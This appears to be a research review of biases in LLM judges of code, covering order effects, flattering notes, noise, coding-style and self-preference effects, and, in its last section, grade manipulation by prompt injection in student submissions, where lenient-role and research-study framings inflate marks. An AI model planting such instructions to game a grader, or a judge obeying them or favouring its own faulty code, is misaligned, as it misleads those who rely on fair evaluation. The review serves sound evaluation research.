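*Bias in the Loop* tested twelve cues on the CodeJudgeBench pairs. One is the order of the two candidates. The other eleven are short notes in the prompt that describe the candidates, such as a note that the first is a refined revision and the second the original draft. The notes are the same for every pair, regardless of the code.

The favourable or distinctive half of each note always describes the first candidate. The researchers ran every pair in both orders, so that half described the correct candidate in one run and the wrong one in the other. Both runs are needed to interpret the results. If a note makes the judge choose the first candidate more often, accuracy rises when that candidate is correct and falls when it is wrong, even though the judge has become no better at reading code.

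The two open judges were Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, both small models from 2025 or earlier. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of correct choices when the correct candidate came first, then the percentage when it came second.

| Note about the first candidate | Qwen3-4B: solutions | Repairs | Tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B: solutions | Repairs | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 68 / 75 | 74 / 80 | 58 / 71 | 61 / 44 | 67 / 49 | 62 / 38 |
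| Refined revision | 77 / 65 | 84 / 68 | 58 / 70 | 87 / 17 | 88 / 20 | 88 / 13 |
| Confident tone | 76 / 67 | 84 / 74 | 65 / 60 | 93 / 8 | 93 / 13 | 88 / 12 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74 / 70 | 83 / 71 | 64 / 66 | 74 / 32 | 79 / 33 | 75 / 24 |
| Follows an expert handbook | 72 / 72 | 79 / 73 | 50 / 68 | 78 / 24 | 83 / 27 | 82 / 20 |
| Written by AlphaCode2 | 70 / 76 | 78 / 79 | 43 / 73 | 66 / 39 | 72 / 42 | 61 / 37 |
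| Written by the judge's own model family | 67 / 74 | 74 / 79 | 55 / 73 | 64 / 46 | 67 / 46 | 57 / 40 |
| Focuses on the final answer | 68 / 74 | 74 / 78 | 56 / 70 | 49 / 56 | 60 / 56 | 50 / 51 |
| Belongs to "minority groups" | 65 / 79 | 71 / 81 | 47 / 76 | 48 / 58 | 59 / 55 | 40 / 59 |
| 90% of developers preferred this style | 61 / 76 | 70 / 84 | 44 / 74 | 58 / 47 | 66 / 46 | 52 / 51 |
| Rich formatting and trivia ("distraction") | 64 / 80 | 68 / 81 | 42 / 80 | 55 / 50 | 65 / 50 | 48 / 56 |
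| Extended and highly detailed ("verbosity") | 58 / 80 | 69 / 81 | 43 / 80 | 30 / 72 | 51 / 62 | 25 / 75 |

The note about a confident tone raised Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy on solutions from 61% to 93% when the correct candidate came first, and lowered it from 44% to 8% when the correct candidate came second. A study that used only the first order would have reported a 32-point improvement, but the average over both orders fell from 52.6% to 50.5%. The judge was already close to guessing without a note, and this note increased how often it chose the first candidate from 58% to 92% of pairs.

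Qwen3-4B was a better judge, and most notes changed its preference with little effect on its average accuracy. When it compared solutions, the "refined" note raised the share of cases in which it chose the first candidate from 46% to 56%, while average accuracy stayed at about 71%. This is the pairwise counterpart of a threshold shift. Some notes reduced accuracy when the judge compared tests. The AlphaCode2 note, for example, lowered its average from 65% to 58%.

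Qwen3-4B's figures, however, cover less than half of the pairs, because it gave a readable verdict only 44% of the time. It often kept writing until it ran out of space or started solving the problem itself. If a note changed which pairs got a readable verdict, the rows of the table cover somewhat different sets of pairs.

#### The GPT results

The third judge was an unspecified version of GPT. To save money, the researchers tested it only with the correct candidate first. In test generation, its accuracy was 77.46% without a note, 60.96% with the distraction note and 62.51% with the AlphaCode2 note. The paper's introduction gives 62.51% as the result for the distraction note, but its detailed results list that figure under the AlphaCode2 note.

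A drop of 15 or 16 points in this arrangement doesn't show that GPT became a worse judge. With the distraction note in its prompt, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on tests fell by 16.5 points when the correct candidate came first and rose by 9.3 points when it came second.

The GPT figures have a more serious problem. In test generation, GPT's overall accuracy is exactly 19.03 points above Qwen3-4B's in all twelve conditions. The gap is always 12.48 points for solutions and 8.50 for repairs. Two separately measured models would not differ by the same amount, to two decimal places, in every condition. Whatever the cause, these figures can't count as independent evidence that the notes affect GPT.

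#### What the notes measure

As with the cues in security review, some of the notes are not purely superficial, because an unsure judge has some reason to prefer a candidate that someone has "edited for clarity and correctness", though preferring a confident tone is harder to justify.

The verbosity result does not necessarily contradict the finding that longer programs made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient, because Moon and colleagues lengthened the programs, whereas this note only describes a candidate as extended and leaves the code unchanged. The two small judges may treat "extended" as a criticism and still judge longer code more leniently.

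The researchers also looked at the probabilities behind Qwen2.5-Coder's choices on one easy and one hard pair. On the hard pair, where the correct candidate came first, the judge gave it a probability of 0.012, which rose to 0.707 with the note about a confident tone. On the easy pair, where the correct candidate came second, the same note lowered its probability from 0.977 to 0.594 without changing the verdict. Two pairs are too few to support a general conclusion, but the hard one shows that a cue can overturn even a confident verdict.

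### Names and authorship

In the table, notes about authorship had fairly small effects on the judging of solutions and repairs. Telling a judge that its own model family wrote the first candidate hardly mattered. Podivilov and colleagues got a different result when they had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each compare real sessions by those same two models. The judges disagreed about the winner in 23% of 157 comparisons. In 18% of the comparisons, each judge preferred its own family's agent, and in 5% each preferred the other's. The prompt called the candidates Agent 1 and Agent 2, so the preference probably came from the work itself rather than a label.

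Labels have clearer effects on ordinary text, where quality is more a matter of opinion. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), labeling blog posts "Claude" raised their scores and labeling them "Gemini" lowered them. Because these are real model names, a judge could be responding to a model's reputation as much as to its own identity. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) put the label in the filename and found a small average preference for human authors over language models. Texts without an informative label often scored lower than texts attributed to either. Labels often changed individual scores by more than the average effect, so an average near zero can hide sizeable changes.

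The order of model names in a prompt can also reveal the correct answer. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), judges had to match two programs to the two named models that wrote them. The researchers shuffled the programs, but at first the names moved with them, so the first name always matched the first program. Eight runs with this prompt gave accuracies of 86% to 99%. The researchers kept those runs only as a warning and shuffled the names separately for their main results.

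### Comments and explanations around the code

False comments can mislead a judge, but judges scored slightly lower when Jiang and colleagues removed all comments. Twelve judges compared pairs of solutions, with each candidate shown in three versions. They averaged 71.4% with the full response, including the explanation around the code, 70.3% with the code and its comments, and 69.3% with the comments removed.

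The differences are small but fairly consistent. Ten of the twelve judges did worse when the comments were removed, and eleven did better with the full response than with the code alone. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest judge, which scored 82.0% with the code alone and 80.6% with the full response. The benefit of the explanations came almost entirely from Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions, for which they raised average accuracy by 3.3 points. The gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions was 0.1 points, and Claude's responses usually contained only code.

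These comments and explanations, which nobody wrote to deceive a judge, describe what the author was trying to do. This can help a judge notice where the code fails to do it. Text that could be used to manipulate a judge therefore also carries some useful information when the author is honest.

### Separating cues, order and noise

When a verdict changes between two calls, the cause could be a cue, the order or noise. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that 25% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's verdicts and 76% of Llama 3 8B's failed to reverse when the two answers swapped places. As with edited code, only repeating the identical prompt shows how much of this is noise. To separate the effect of the cue from that of the order, a tester has to swap the candidates without a cue, then add the cue to each candidate in each order.

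Cues and order can interact. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges always declared a tie between two identical plain texts, in either order. Order effects appeared only when one candidate had something that looked like a citation. *Bias in the Loop* always attached its notes to the first candidate, so its results don't show whether the note "refined" would help a second candidate as much.

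#### How often judges repeat themselves

*Bias in the Loop* measured noise by running each prompt twice at temperature 0.6, which leaves some randomness in the output. Without a note, Qwen3-4B gave the same verdict twice on 84% of solutions, 91% of repairs and 71% of tests. Qwen2.5-Coder did so on 59%, 66% and 50%, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

With the note about a confident tone, Qwen2.5-Coder's consistency figures rose to 86%, 87% and 81%, but its average accuracy didn't improve. On solutions, it now chose the first candidate 92% of the time. A judge that picked at random, with a 92% chance of picking the first candidate, would give the same verdict in two independent runs 85% of the time (0.92² + 0.08²). Qwen2.5-Coder's preference for the first candidate would therefore produce almost exactly its new consistency by itself.

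*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured the noise that remains at temperature zero by running four judges ten times each on public collections of general questions. Between any two runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed an average of 0.13% of its verdicts on one collection, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%, depending on the collection. The changes were concentrated in close calls. In a pilot with 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 20% of them, and two runs disagreed on those questions 32% of the time, for an overall flip rate of 6.4%.

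Haiku was the steadiest judge in this study but had the strongest position bias in *BayesJudge*, which used different tasks. Gemini 3 Pro was both steady and biased by position in a single study, *MEDit-Bench* (2026), which compares edited videos. It repeated 83% to 87% of its verdicts when the candidate order stayed the same, but the win rates shifted greatly when the order changed.

#### Effects on a published ranking

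Noise does the least damage to a ranking because it largely averages out over many questions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Ayyagari got the same top one, top three and top five of ten models in every run. With the noisier Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of all pairs of runs. Even with Gemini, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be reliable, mainly because each collection has a limited number of questions, which more runs of the judge wouldn't fix.

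The effect of order bias on a model's win rate depends on how often the model comes first. Suppose a judge picks the first candidate regardless of quality in 40% of comparisons and judges properly in the rest, and that a model would win 70% of comparisons under proper judging. It will win 82% if it always comes first (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7), 42% if it always comes second, and 62% if the order is balanced. Balancing keeps the better model ahead in this example but makes its lead look smaller, so real differences are harder to detect. If every model in a ranking comes second to the same reference answer, as in Ayyagari's main experiment, a bias toward the first candidate lowers all the win rates, and the ranking may still be correct even though the percentages are wrong.

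A cue is the most harmful of the three when it always accompanies the same model, such as a visible name or a habit of describing its work as refined. Swapping the order doesn't remove the cue, and repeating the run only makes the biased result look more certain. With Qwen3-4B, the "refined" note gave the first candidate about 10 more wins per 100 comparisons of solutions. That advantage could easily reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

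## Preferences for an overall coding style

A model's coding style is harder to remove from a comparison than its name or a flattering note, which can be deleted from the prompt. Style includes how the model divides a task into functions, how many files it changes and how much it explains, and it appears in nearly everything the model submits. If a judge prefers one style to another whether or not the code works, models that write in the preferred style will gain a little on every task, and averaging over more tasks won't remove the advantage.

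Models seem to write code in recognisable ways. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (2026) asked general-purpose models whether a person or a model had written some code. GPT-5-mini was good at this, while several others gave the same answer almost every time. The verdicts varied markedly depending on which model had written the code.

### High scores for patches that pass no tests

In *The effort halo* (2026), the software vendor Faros AI audits its own judge. Faros replays a customer's past programming tasks with different AI models, partly to help the customer decide which model to pay for. One model explores the project and writes a weighted rubric for each task. A second model scores each patch from 0 to 1 against the rubric, without running the code or seeing which model wrote it.

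To audit this judge, Faros used tasks that do have tests and looked at the patches that failed them. Seven models had attempted the first set, 217 feature requests from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real projects. Failed patches from Gemini Flash 3 scored 0.87 on average, followed by GPT-5 at 0.86, Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.85 and Gemini Pro 3.1 at 0.80. Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 had the lowest average, 0.68.

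Part of that spread is legitimate, because stronger models' failed patches tend to be closer to correct and so deserve more credit. Faros therefore compared only patches that passed none of their tests. The highest-scoring model in this group still averaged 0.86, although it had solved only 16% of the tasks. A model that had solved 33% scored lower, even though its failed patches looked closer to valid solutions when Faros reviewed them by hand.

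The judge gives patches that pass no tests an average score of 0.86, which shows that it overrates failed work. That average alone is weak evidence of a style effect, because the rubric might omit the requirement that the patch violates. The evidence for a style effect is the difference between models.

A patch can also fail every test for a trivial reason, such as a broken import, and still deserve a high score. Faros found that such cases made up only about 1% of the high-scoring failures on another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where it had kept the full test logs. The share could be higher for new features, because a single wrong function name can cause every test that calls the function to fail.

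#### The same model with different software around it

On SWE-bench Verified, Faros compared patches from 15 harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that lets it read files, run commands and submit a patch. Average scores for patches that passed no tests differed by up to 0.35 between submissions. For two older models, Faros could also compare harnesses using the same model. The table shows the average scores of these models' failed patches.

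| Harness | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| SWE-agent | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Tools | 0.62 | no score given |

Changing the harness moved the score by 0.21 for both models. Faros considers this its strongest evidence, because the model's ability stays constant. But a harness also affects how much a model achieves, for instance by letting it test its work and try again. The table covers all failed patches, including those that passed some tests, so part of the 0.21 may reflect how close the patches came to working.

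This objection applies less to a comparison of four newer systems, which solved similar shares of the tasks, between 58% and 68%. Their average scores on patches that passed no tests differed by up to 0.10. A system that solved 60% had the highest score, and one that solved 66% had the lowest. Four systems are not many, but 0.10 seems a better guide than 0.21 to how much style might affect the scores of close competitors.

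A gap of that size matters only when the models being compared are close in ability. Across models of very different ability, the average score on failed patches still had a rank correlation of 0.94 with true capability. Faros estimates that its judge can reliably separate two models only if their average scores differ by at least about 0.07, which corresponds to roughly ten percentage points in the share of tasks solved. Faros now treats smaller gaps as ties unless a calibration against test results supports a ranking.

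### Why adding the features did not help

Faros first suspected that comments were inflating the judge's scores. The models that the judge overrated most also wrote more comments, with a correlation of 0.50. The correlation was 0.54 for error handling and 0.71 for logging (lines that record what a program is doing as it runs). Faros then edited failed patches without repairing them and had the judge score both versions.

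| Change to a failed patch | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Add neutral comments or comments that repeat the task's wording | −0.009 |
| Add comments claiming the patch is correct and complete | +0.003 |
| Remove the model's own comments | −0.006 |
| Add logging, error handling and comments (Python) | −0.05 |
| Add the same features (TypeScript and JavaScript) | −0.07 |
| Add the same features (Go) | −0.03 |

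None of the three changes to comments had a statistically significant effect, whereas Moon and colleagues found that a two-word claim of correctness made every judge they tested more lenient. Faros's judge had to check a list of specific requirements, which may make a general claim less likely to influence it, but nobody has tested the two formats on the same code.

The larger additions lowered the scores. In the Python test, a frontier model added about nine logging lines, four error-handling wrappers and five comments to each of 149 patches. Faros checked 937 of the insertions mechanically to confirm that the faulty logic was unchanged. The scores fell most on rubric items about staying within the scope of the task, and they fell further when the additions were larger. When the judge rescored unedited patches, their scores hardly changed, so noise doesn't explain the drop.

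These results are compatible with the correlations. A model that logs a lot differs from other models in many ways, any of which could raise its scores. Logging was also too rare to matter much. It appeared in about 3% of the failed patches, and error handling in about 10%. If logging appeared in 3% of a model's patches and raised each of those scores by 0.2, the model's average would rise by only 0.006. The correlations may also be unreliable. If Faros calculated them across its seven models, even 0.71 is below the 0.75 needed for significance at the 5% level.

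After ruling out these features, Faros attributes the remaining differences to the overall structure of the code, such as how a model organises a solution and which abstractions it chooses, but acknowledges that it inferred this by elimination. Differences in functional quality that the tests miss, or rubrics that happen to suit one model's way of solving problems, would produce the same pattern. A more direct test would be to have one model rewrite another's failed patches in its own style, confirm that the behaviour is unchanged, and see whether the scores move toward the rewriting model's.

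Faros changed the judge model and the scoring scale and still found the effect, but it tested only judges that score patches against a rubric without running them.

### Judges compared with developers

For many questions of style, no test can settle which version is better. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* therefore used developers' own choices as the standard. It presents a tool, TRACE, and applies it to about 500 pairs of responses in each of three settings. For each pair, a developer had seen responses from two models and picked one. In completion, an editor suggests code at the cursor; in editing, a developer selects code and describes a change; and in chat, a developer asks for code in conversation.

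The 13 judges were seven general-purpose models (including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025), four models trained for judging, and two reward models. The best judge agreed with developers on 68% of pairs in completion, 56% in editing and 67% in chat, which is 6 to 18 percentage points better than guessing.

Even these figures overstate the judges' performance, because they exclude every pair on which a judge changed its choice when the responses swapped places. Atla Selene 1, the best judge in chat by this measure, scores only 24% there if those pairs count as failures. GPT-5 mini was much more consistent, scoring 66% on its consistent choices and 58% over all pairs.

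#### How TRACE looks for the reasons

TRACE then tries to explain the disagreements in three steps.

1. GPT-4o reads samples of the pairs and lists ways in which the responses differ. Three engineers also explain their own preferences on 30 pairs from each setting. A language model merges the two lists into ten criteria per setting.
2. For each pair and criterion, GPT-5.1 decides which response does better. The score *s* is 1 for the second response, −1 for the first and 0 for a tie. GPT-5.1 sees each pair in both orders, and the score is 0 if its answers conflict.
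3. A logistic regression estimates how much weight each criterion carries, once for the developers' choices and once for each judge's.

In its simplest form, the regression is

log-odds of choosing the second response = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀

where each β is the weight of one criterion. If a judge's β is higher than the developers', the judge values that criterion more than they do.

In chat, GPT-5's weight for explaining the code was 0.355 higher than the developers'. Since e^0.355 is about 1.43, a better explanation multiplied the odds of GPT-5 choosing a response by a factor about 43% larger than it did for developers. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Skywork Critic, a model trained for judging, showed similar gaps. Several judges also gave too little weight to detail specific to the developer's problem.

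In editing, judges undervalued explicit, clear code, such as `active_users = len(u)` with a comment rather than `a = len(u)`. The gap was significant only for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B, and Skywork Critic overvalued clear code instead. The evidence was stronger in completion, where five judges undervalued clarity and four overvalued code that matched the expected logic.

Some of these gaps are probably due to chance. With 13 judges and ten criteria in each of three settings, TRACE makes 390 comparisons and finds 35 significant gaps. If no judge differed from the developers, chance alone would produce about 20 at the 5% level. In editing, TRACE finds six gaps, where chance alone would produce six or seven. TRACE also pools the judges and finds significant gaps on eight criteria. But it compares every judge's weights with the same estimate of the developers' weights, so an error in that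 estimate would make all 13 judges look biased in the same direction.

For completion, the researchers kept only pairs in which the developer accepted the second suggestion, because people may accept the first without really comparing the two. The results therefore describe developers who passed over the first suggestion, and their tastes may not be typical.

#### How far developers agree with each other

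Developers also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge could do. For 30 pairs in each setting, several people chose between the same responses. The majority's choice matched the original developer's in 83% of completion pairs, 67% of editing pairs and 70% of chat pairs.

In chat, GPT-5 mini's 66% on its consistent choices is close to the 70% that a human majority achieved. The human figures are also imprecise. Agreement on 20 of 30 editing pairs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 81%, so the best judge's 56% could be far below human performance or about the same. Low scores on this benchmark may partly reflect choices that were a matter of taste.

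For the same reason, a judge can differ from the developers without being biased toward a superficial feature. A clear explanation can be a real merit in a chat response, even if the developers in this sample cared less about it than GPT-5 did. The results matter most to people who use a judge to predict what developers will want.

### Favouring one's own code

A judge that prefers a certain coding style may well prefer code like its own. But a model may also pick its own program because that program is better, so researchers need to know which program works before they can treat self-preference as a bias. In the comparison of GPT-5.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, each judge tended to favour its own family's agent, but the results didn't show which agent had done better work.

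#### The bias coefficient

In their 2025 study, Crupi and colleagues calculated a bias coefficient for every combination of a judge and an author. It is the share of programs that the judge accepts minus the share that pass their tests, which works out as

bias coefficient = (wrong programs accepted − correct programs rejected) / all programs judged.

A positive value means the judge overrates the author. Zero can mean the two kinds of error cancel out, so it doesn't show that the judge is accurate.

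GPT-4-turbo's coefficient was 0.41 for its own Java code and between 0.19 and 0.35 for code from the seven other models. The highest of those seven was for GPT-3.5-turbo, which belongs to the same family. The difference between GPT-4-turbo's verdicts on its own code and on other models' code was statistically significant, but Crupi and colleagues classed its size as negligible. The other usable judges showed no self-preference. GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, had a coefficient of 0.13 for its own code and 0.14 for CodeLlama 7B's.

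The coefficient depends on how often the author is right, even when the judge treats all authors alike. At GPT-4-turbo's overall error rates for Java (50% on wrong programs and 28% on correct ones), an author who is right 20% of the time gets a coefficient of 0.34 (0.8 × 0.50 − 0.2 × 0.28), one who is right half the time gets 0.11, and one who is always right gets −0.28.

#### Comparing mistakes with mistakes

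In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models, mostly from 2024, compare their own solutions to short Python exercises with those of seven other models. Exactly one program in each pair passed its tests, and the judges saw each pair in both orders. Models that wrote better code were also better at judging it (correlation 0.90). On these exercises and on general knowledge questions, when the largest Qwen and Llama models preferred their own answer, that answer was correct 81% to 89% of the time.

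A judge's preference for its own program is harmful when that program is wrong and the other one is right. Large models still chose their own program in roughly 50% to 75% of these cases. This may reflect a strong bias, or a model that couldn't solve an exercise may also be unable to recognise a correct solution, whoever wrote the wrong one.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from a third model. If P is the probability that the judge votes for an answer over the correct one, then

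excess self-preference = P(own wrong answer) − P(another model's wrong answer).

On the Python exercises, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong programs an average probability of 25.8%, compared with about 15.5% for other models' wrong programs. This excess of 10.3 percentage points was the largest among the 11 judges on code. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong programs 38.7%, an excess of 9.0 points, and Qwen2.5-3B gave its own 50.1%, an excess of about zero. The excess was significant for seven judges.

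Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this correction, across 37,448 comparisons on tasks including mathematics and translation. The raw figures for large models on code are well below those Chen, Wei and colleagues reported, and it's not clear why. The conclusion depends less on these raw figures than on the comparison between two wrong answers, which earlier experiments lacked.

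Even the remaining excess may not be a preference for the judge's own style. A model that misreads an exercise will write code to fit its misreading, and may then accept that code because it still misreads the exercise. It could still reject a third model's program with a different mistake. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only wrong answers that matched the judge's, but matching is easier for multiple-choice questions than for programs.

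#### Newer models and objective criteria

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested newer judges on objective criteria. They turned 5,685 unit tests for 177 programming problems into rubric items and asked 12 judges to decide from the code alone whether a program would pass each one. For the tests that programs failed, they compared how often each judge wrongly predicted a pass for its own programs and for those of unrelated models.

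GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts right, but it was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself. This ratio was about 6 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Qwen3-235B it was 0.8, which was not significantly different from 1, the value that would indicate no self-preference.

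A ratio of 20 means that GPT-5 wrongly passes failed tests 20 times as often for its own programs as for other models' programs, not that it adds 20 points to its own scores. For example, if it wrongly passed 1% of the failed tests for other models' programs, it would wrongly pass 20% for its own. GPT-5 makes so few of these errors on other models' code that even a moderate error rate on its own code produces a very large ratio.

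Better models also tend to make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to catch. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by the 12 judges' average accuracy on them. GPT-5's ratio was still 14 and 15 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next. General difficulty therefore can't be the whole explanation, but some programs may be hard for GPT-5 in particular. When GPT-5 judges a faulty program it wrote, it may repeat its original mistake in working out what the program should return.

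A model's own errors are not always the hardest for it to catch. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), the quality of the judge mattered more than whether it had written the code. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, accepted 45% of its own wrong programs. The larger Qwen3-8B accepted 26% of the same programs, and Gemma 3 12B, from another family, accepted 60%.

#### Recognition or familiarity

A judge can favour its own answers without knowing that it wrote them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even with the names hidden. Revealing the names reduced the effect by about 8%. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own. These results fit a preference for certain qualities of the text better than a preference for particular names.

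*Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies the style of the text as one influence on self-preference, along with the data used late in the judge's training. According to *Style, Not Self*, models use surface cues to match programs to their authors. No study has yet changed only the style of a judge's own code to see whether the judge still prefers it.

### Reward models and familiar wording

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured a related effect in five reward models, which scored 4,800 chat responses from a collection written by 24 language models. The responses were not code, so the result is only indirect evidence about judges of programs.

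To measure how closely a response resembled a given model's style, the researchers calculated how probable that model found the text, on a logarithmic scale and per byte. Some text is easy for any model to predict, so they subtracted the median value for the other models in a panel of ten. For a model *m*,

relative familiarity = log-probability per byte under *m* − median for the other models.

A high value means the response is unusually typical of that model. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between this value and the reward.

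The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for the five reward models, which is small but well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance with 4,800 responses. Squaring a correlation gives a rough estimate of the share of variation in reward ranks associated with style, which here averages about 1%. Each reward model had stronger correlations with certain language models, between 0.2 and 0.4 in absolute value, or about 4% to 16% of the variation. Some of these were negative, meaning that resembling those language models was associated with a lower reward.

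Fein and colleagues interpret the correlations as rewards and penalties for particular styles. But as with logging in the Faros audit, a correlation doesn't show that changing the style would change the score. Text that is typical of a capable model may also be more helpful, so a reward model that scored only helpfulness would appear to favour the capable model's style. They checked that the correlations persisted with other panels of models and other ways of normalising the probabilities, but this doesn't separate style from quality.

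## Deliberate manipulation of grades

A judge's bias toward a coding style can shift scores even when no one is trying to exploit it. But a student who needs a pass, or a company with a model on a public leaderboard, has a reason to exploit it deliberately.

### Cues, instructions and searches

An author who wants a better grade can add something that makes the work look better, such as a comment that describes a faulty function as fully tested. The judge could check that claim. If it raises the grade anyway, it has made an error of judgment, because it gave the claim more weight than the code.

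An author can also add an instruction addressed to the judge, such as a comment about what mark to give. Such a comment gives no information about the code. This technique, called prompt injection, can work because a language model receives the instructor's directions and the student's submission as one stretch of text, and has to follow the first while only grading the second. A judge could be excellent at finding bugs and still follow a planted instruction, so a test with planted instructions mainly measures whether the model keeps data and instructions apart.

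Finally, an author can submit many versions of the code to the judge and keep whichever scores best. This search can find cues or instructions that raise the score, and it can expose weaknesses in the judge that nobody would have guessed. It requires access to the judge or to a similar one. The results are also harder to interpret, because the best of many scores tends to be high partly by luck.

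This division of the field is unusual. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, groups attacks by whether the judge is the target or the tool.

### Instructions hidden in student code

Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025), in *How to Trick Your AI TA*, tested cues and instructions on student programs. They collected about 25,000 submissions from four academic sources and chose incorrect solutions, so that a high mark would be undeserved. The rubric had 100 marks: 30 for correctness on general cases, 30 for edge cases, 15 each for time and memory use, and 10 for format. The judge returned only five numbers, without an explanation.

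The six judges were GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, all from 2024 or 2025. An attempt counted as a success if the mark was more than 15% above the one the rubric justified. The table covers eight of the 17 families of added text.

| What the added text does | Mean success | Range across models | Average marks above the true mark |
|---|---|---|---|
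| Assigns the grader a lenient role | 88% | 58% to 98% | 50.9 |
| Presents the request as part of a research study | 47% | 13% to 97% | 18.6 |
| Builds up from small concessions to full marks | 35% | 24% to 49% | 3.1 |
| Appeals to rapport with the grader | 35% | 26% to 43% | 5.8 |
| Appeals to fairness or normal practice | 26% | 7% to 38% | 0.1 |
| Plainly demands full marks | 25% | 4% to 52% | 0.6 |
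| Adds emoji or rare symbols | 22% | 10% to 41% | −6.3 |
| Claims evidence, such as passed tests | 12% | 5% to 20% | −12.2 |

The lenient role was by far the most effective. It gave incorrect programs an average of about 51 marks more than they deserved.

The lenient role may not explain the whole effect, though. The paper prints an example of the lenient role, the research study and the plain demand, and all three contain the same claim that the code is correct and the same demand for full marks, differing only in the framing. The demand had little effect by itself, so the framing evidently matters a great deal, but the study did not include a lenient role without the demand.

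The four persuasive families (concessions, rapport, norms and claimed evidence) averaged 27%, slightly below the 31% average for all 17 families. These results don't support the abstract's claim that persuasion, along with role play, is a particular weakness. Claimed evidence, the closest of the four to a pure cue, was the least effective text in the study. By contrast, the two-word claim of correctness in Moon and colleagues' experiment made every judge more lenient.

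The models also had different weaknesses, so a grader that resists one kind of instruction can still be vulnerable to another. The research story worked on GPT-4.1 mini 97% of the time, and the plain demand worked 4% of the time. For Llama 3.2, the figures were 13% and 52%.

#### Whether the numbers hold up

The biggest problem is that Sahoo and colleagues give no success rate for unedited code. They compare each mark with the true one, so an ordinary grading error of more than 15 marks counts as a successful attack. A grader whose errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 20 marks would overshoot by more than 15 marks on about 23% of unedited submissions. The 15 families other than the lenient role and the research story produced marks that averaged about one mark below the true ones. Success rates of 20% to 30% in these families may therefore reflect no manipulation at all. Grading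 error of this kind could not plausibly produce a success rate of 88% and a difference of 51 marks.

The sample also seems to be much smaller than 25,000. Of the 102 success rates in the paper, 98 are exact multiples of 1/122, which suggests that each combination of model and family covers about 122 submissions. A rate of 25% then has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so most of the differences between the weaker families could easily be due to chance.

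Some figures in the text differ from those in the tables. Llama 3.1's mean success rate is 65.8% in the text but 40.4% in the table, which matches the average of the table's entries. Gemma's average inflation is 3.43 marks in the text but 4.26 in the table. The paper also refers to more than twenty strategies but reports 17.

There is also a third measure, harmfulness, which the paper introduces as a calibrated scale of severity. Its formula is

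harmfulness = success rate × score inflation / maximum score

and the published values fit only if the maximum is 10, although the rubric has 100 marks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and the lenient role, 0.91 × 64.8 / 10 gives the published 5.9. Since the measure is just the product of the other two, it adds no information about how serious the misgrading was. One of its entries even has the wrong sign. The lenient-role figures survive all this, because the entries for the six models do average to 88% and 51 marks.

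### Newer graders and other kinds of work

A follow-up, *The Compliance Paradox* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), deals with the baseline problem by comparing each mark with the one that the same model gave the clean submission. It counts a manipulation as successful when the mark rises by more than 15% of the total marks. With the lenient role, the success rate was 95.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 83.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 71.6% for GPT-5, but only 32.4% for GPT-OSS 120B and 29.5% for GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 Mini's average across all the strategies was about 25%, so the lenient role made little difference to it. These rates come from samples of 650 or 2,500 submissions.

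Sahoo and colleagues argue that training models to be helpful and obedient makes them worse graders, and that the effect is strongest in the more capable models. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Manipulation succeeded most often against Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models (97.1%), while the much larger GPT-OSS 120B had one of the lowest rates. Sahoo and colleagues also attribute the high success rate against GPT-5 in C++ (91%, compared with 62% in Python) to long comments. But Java allows the same kind of comment, and the rate there was 60%.

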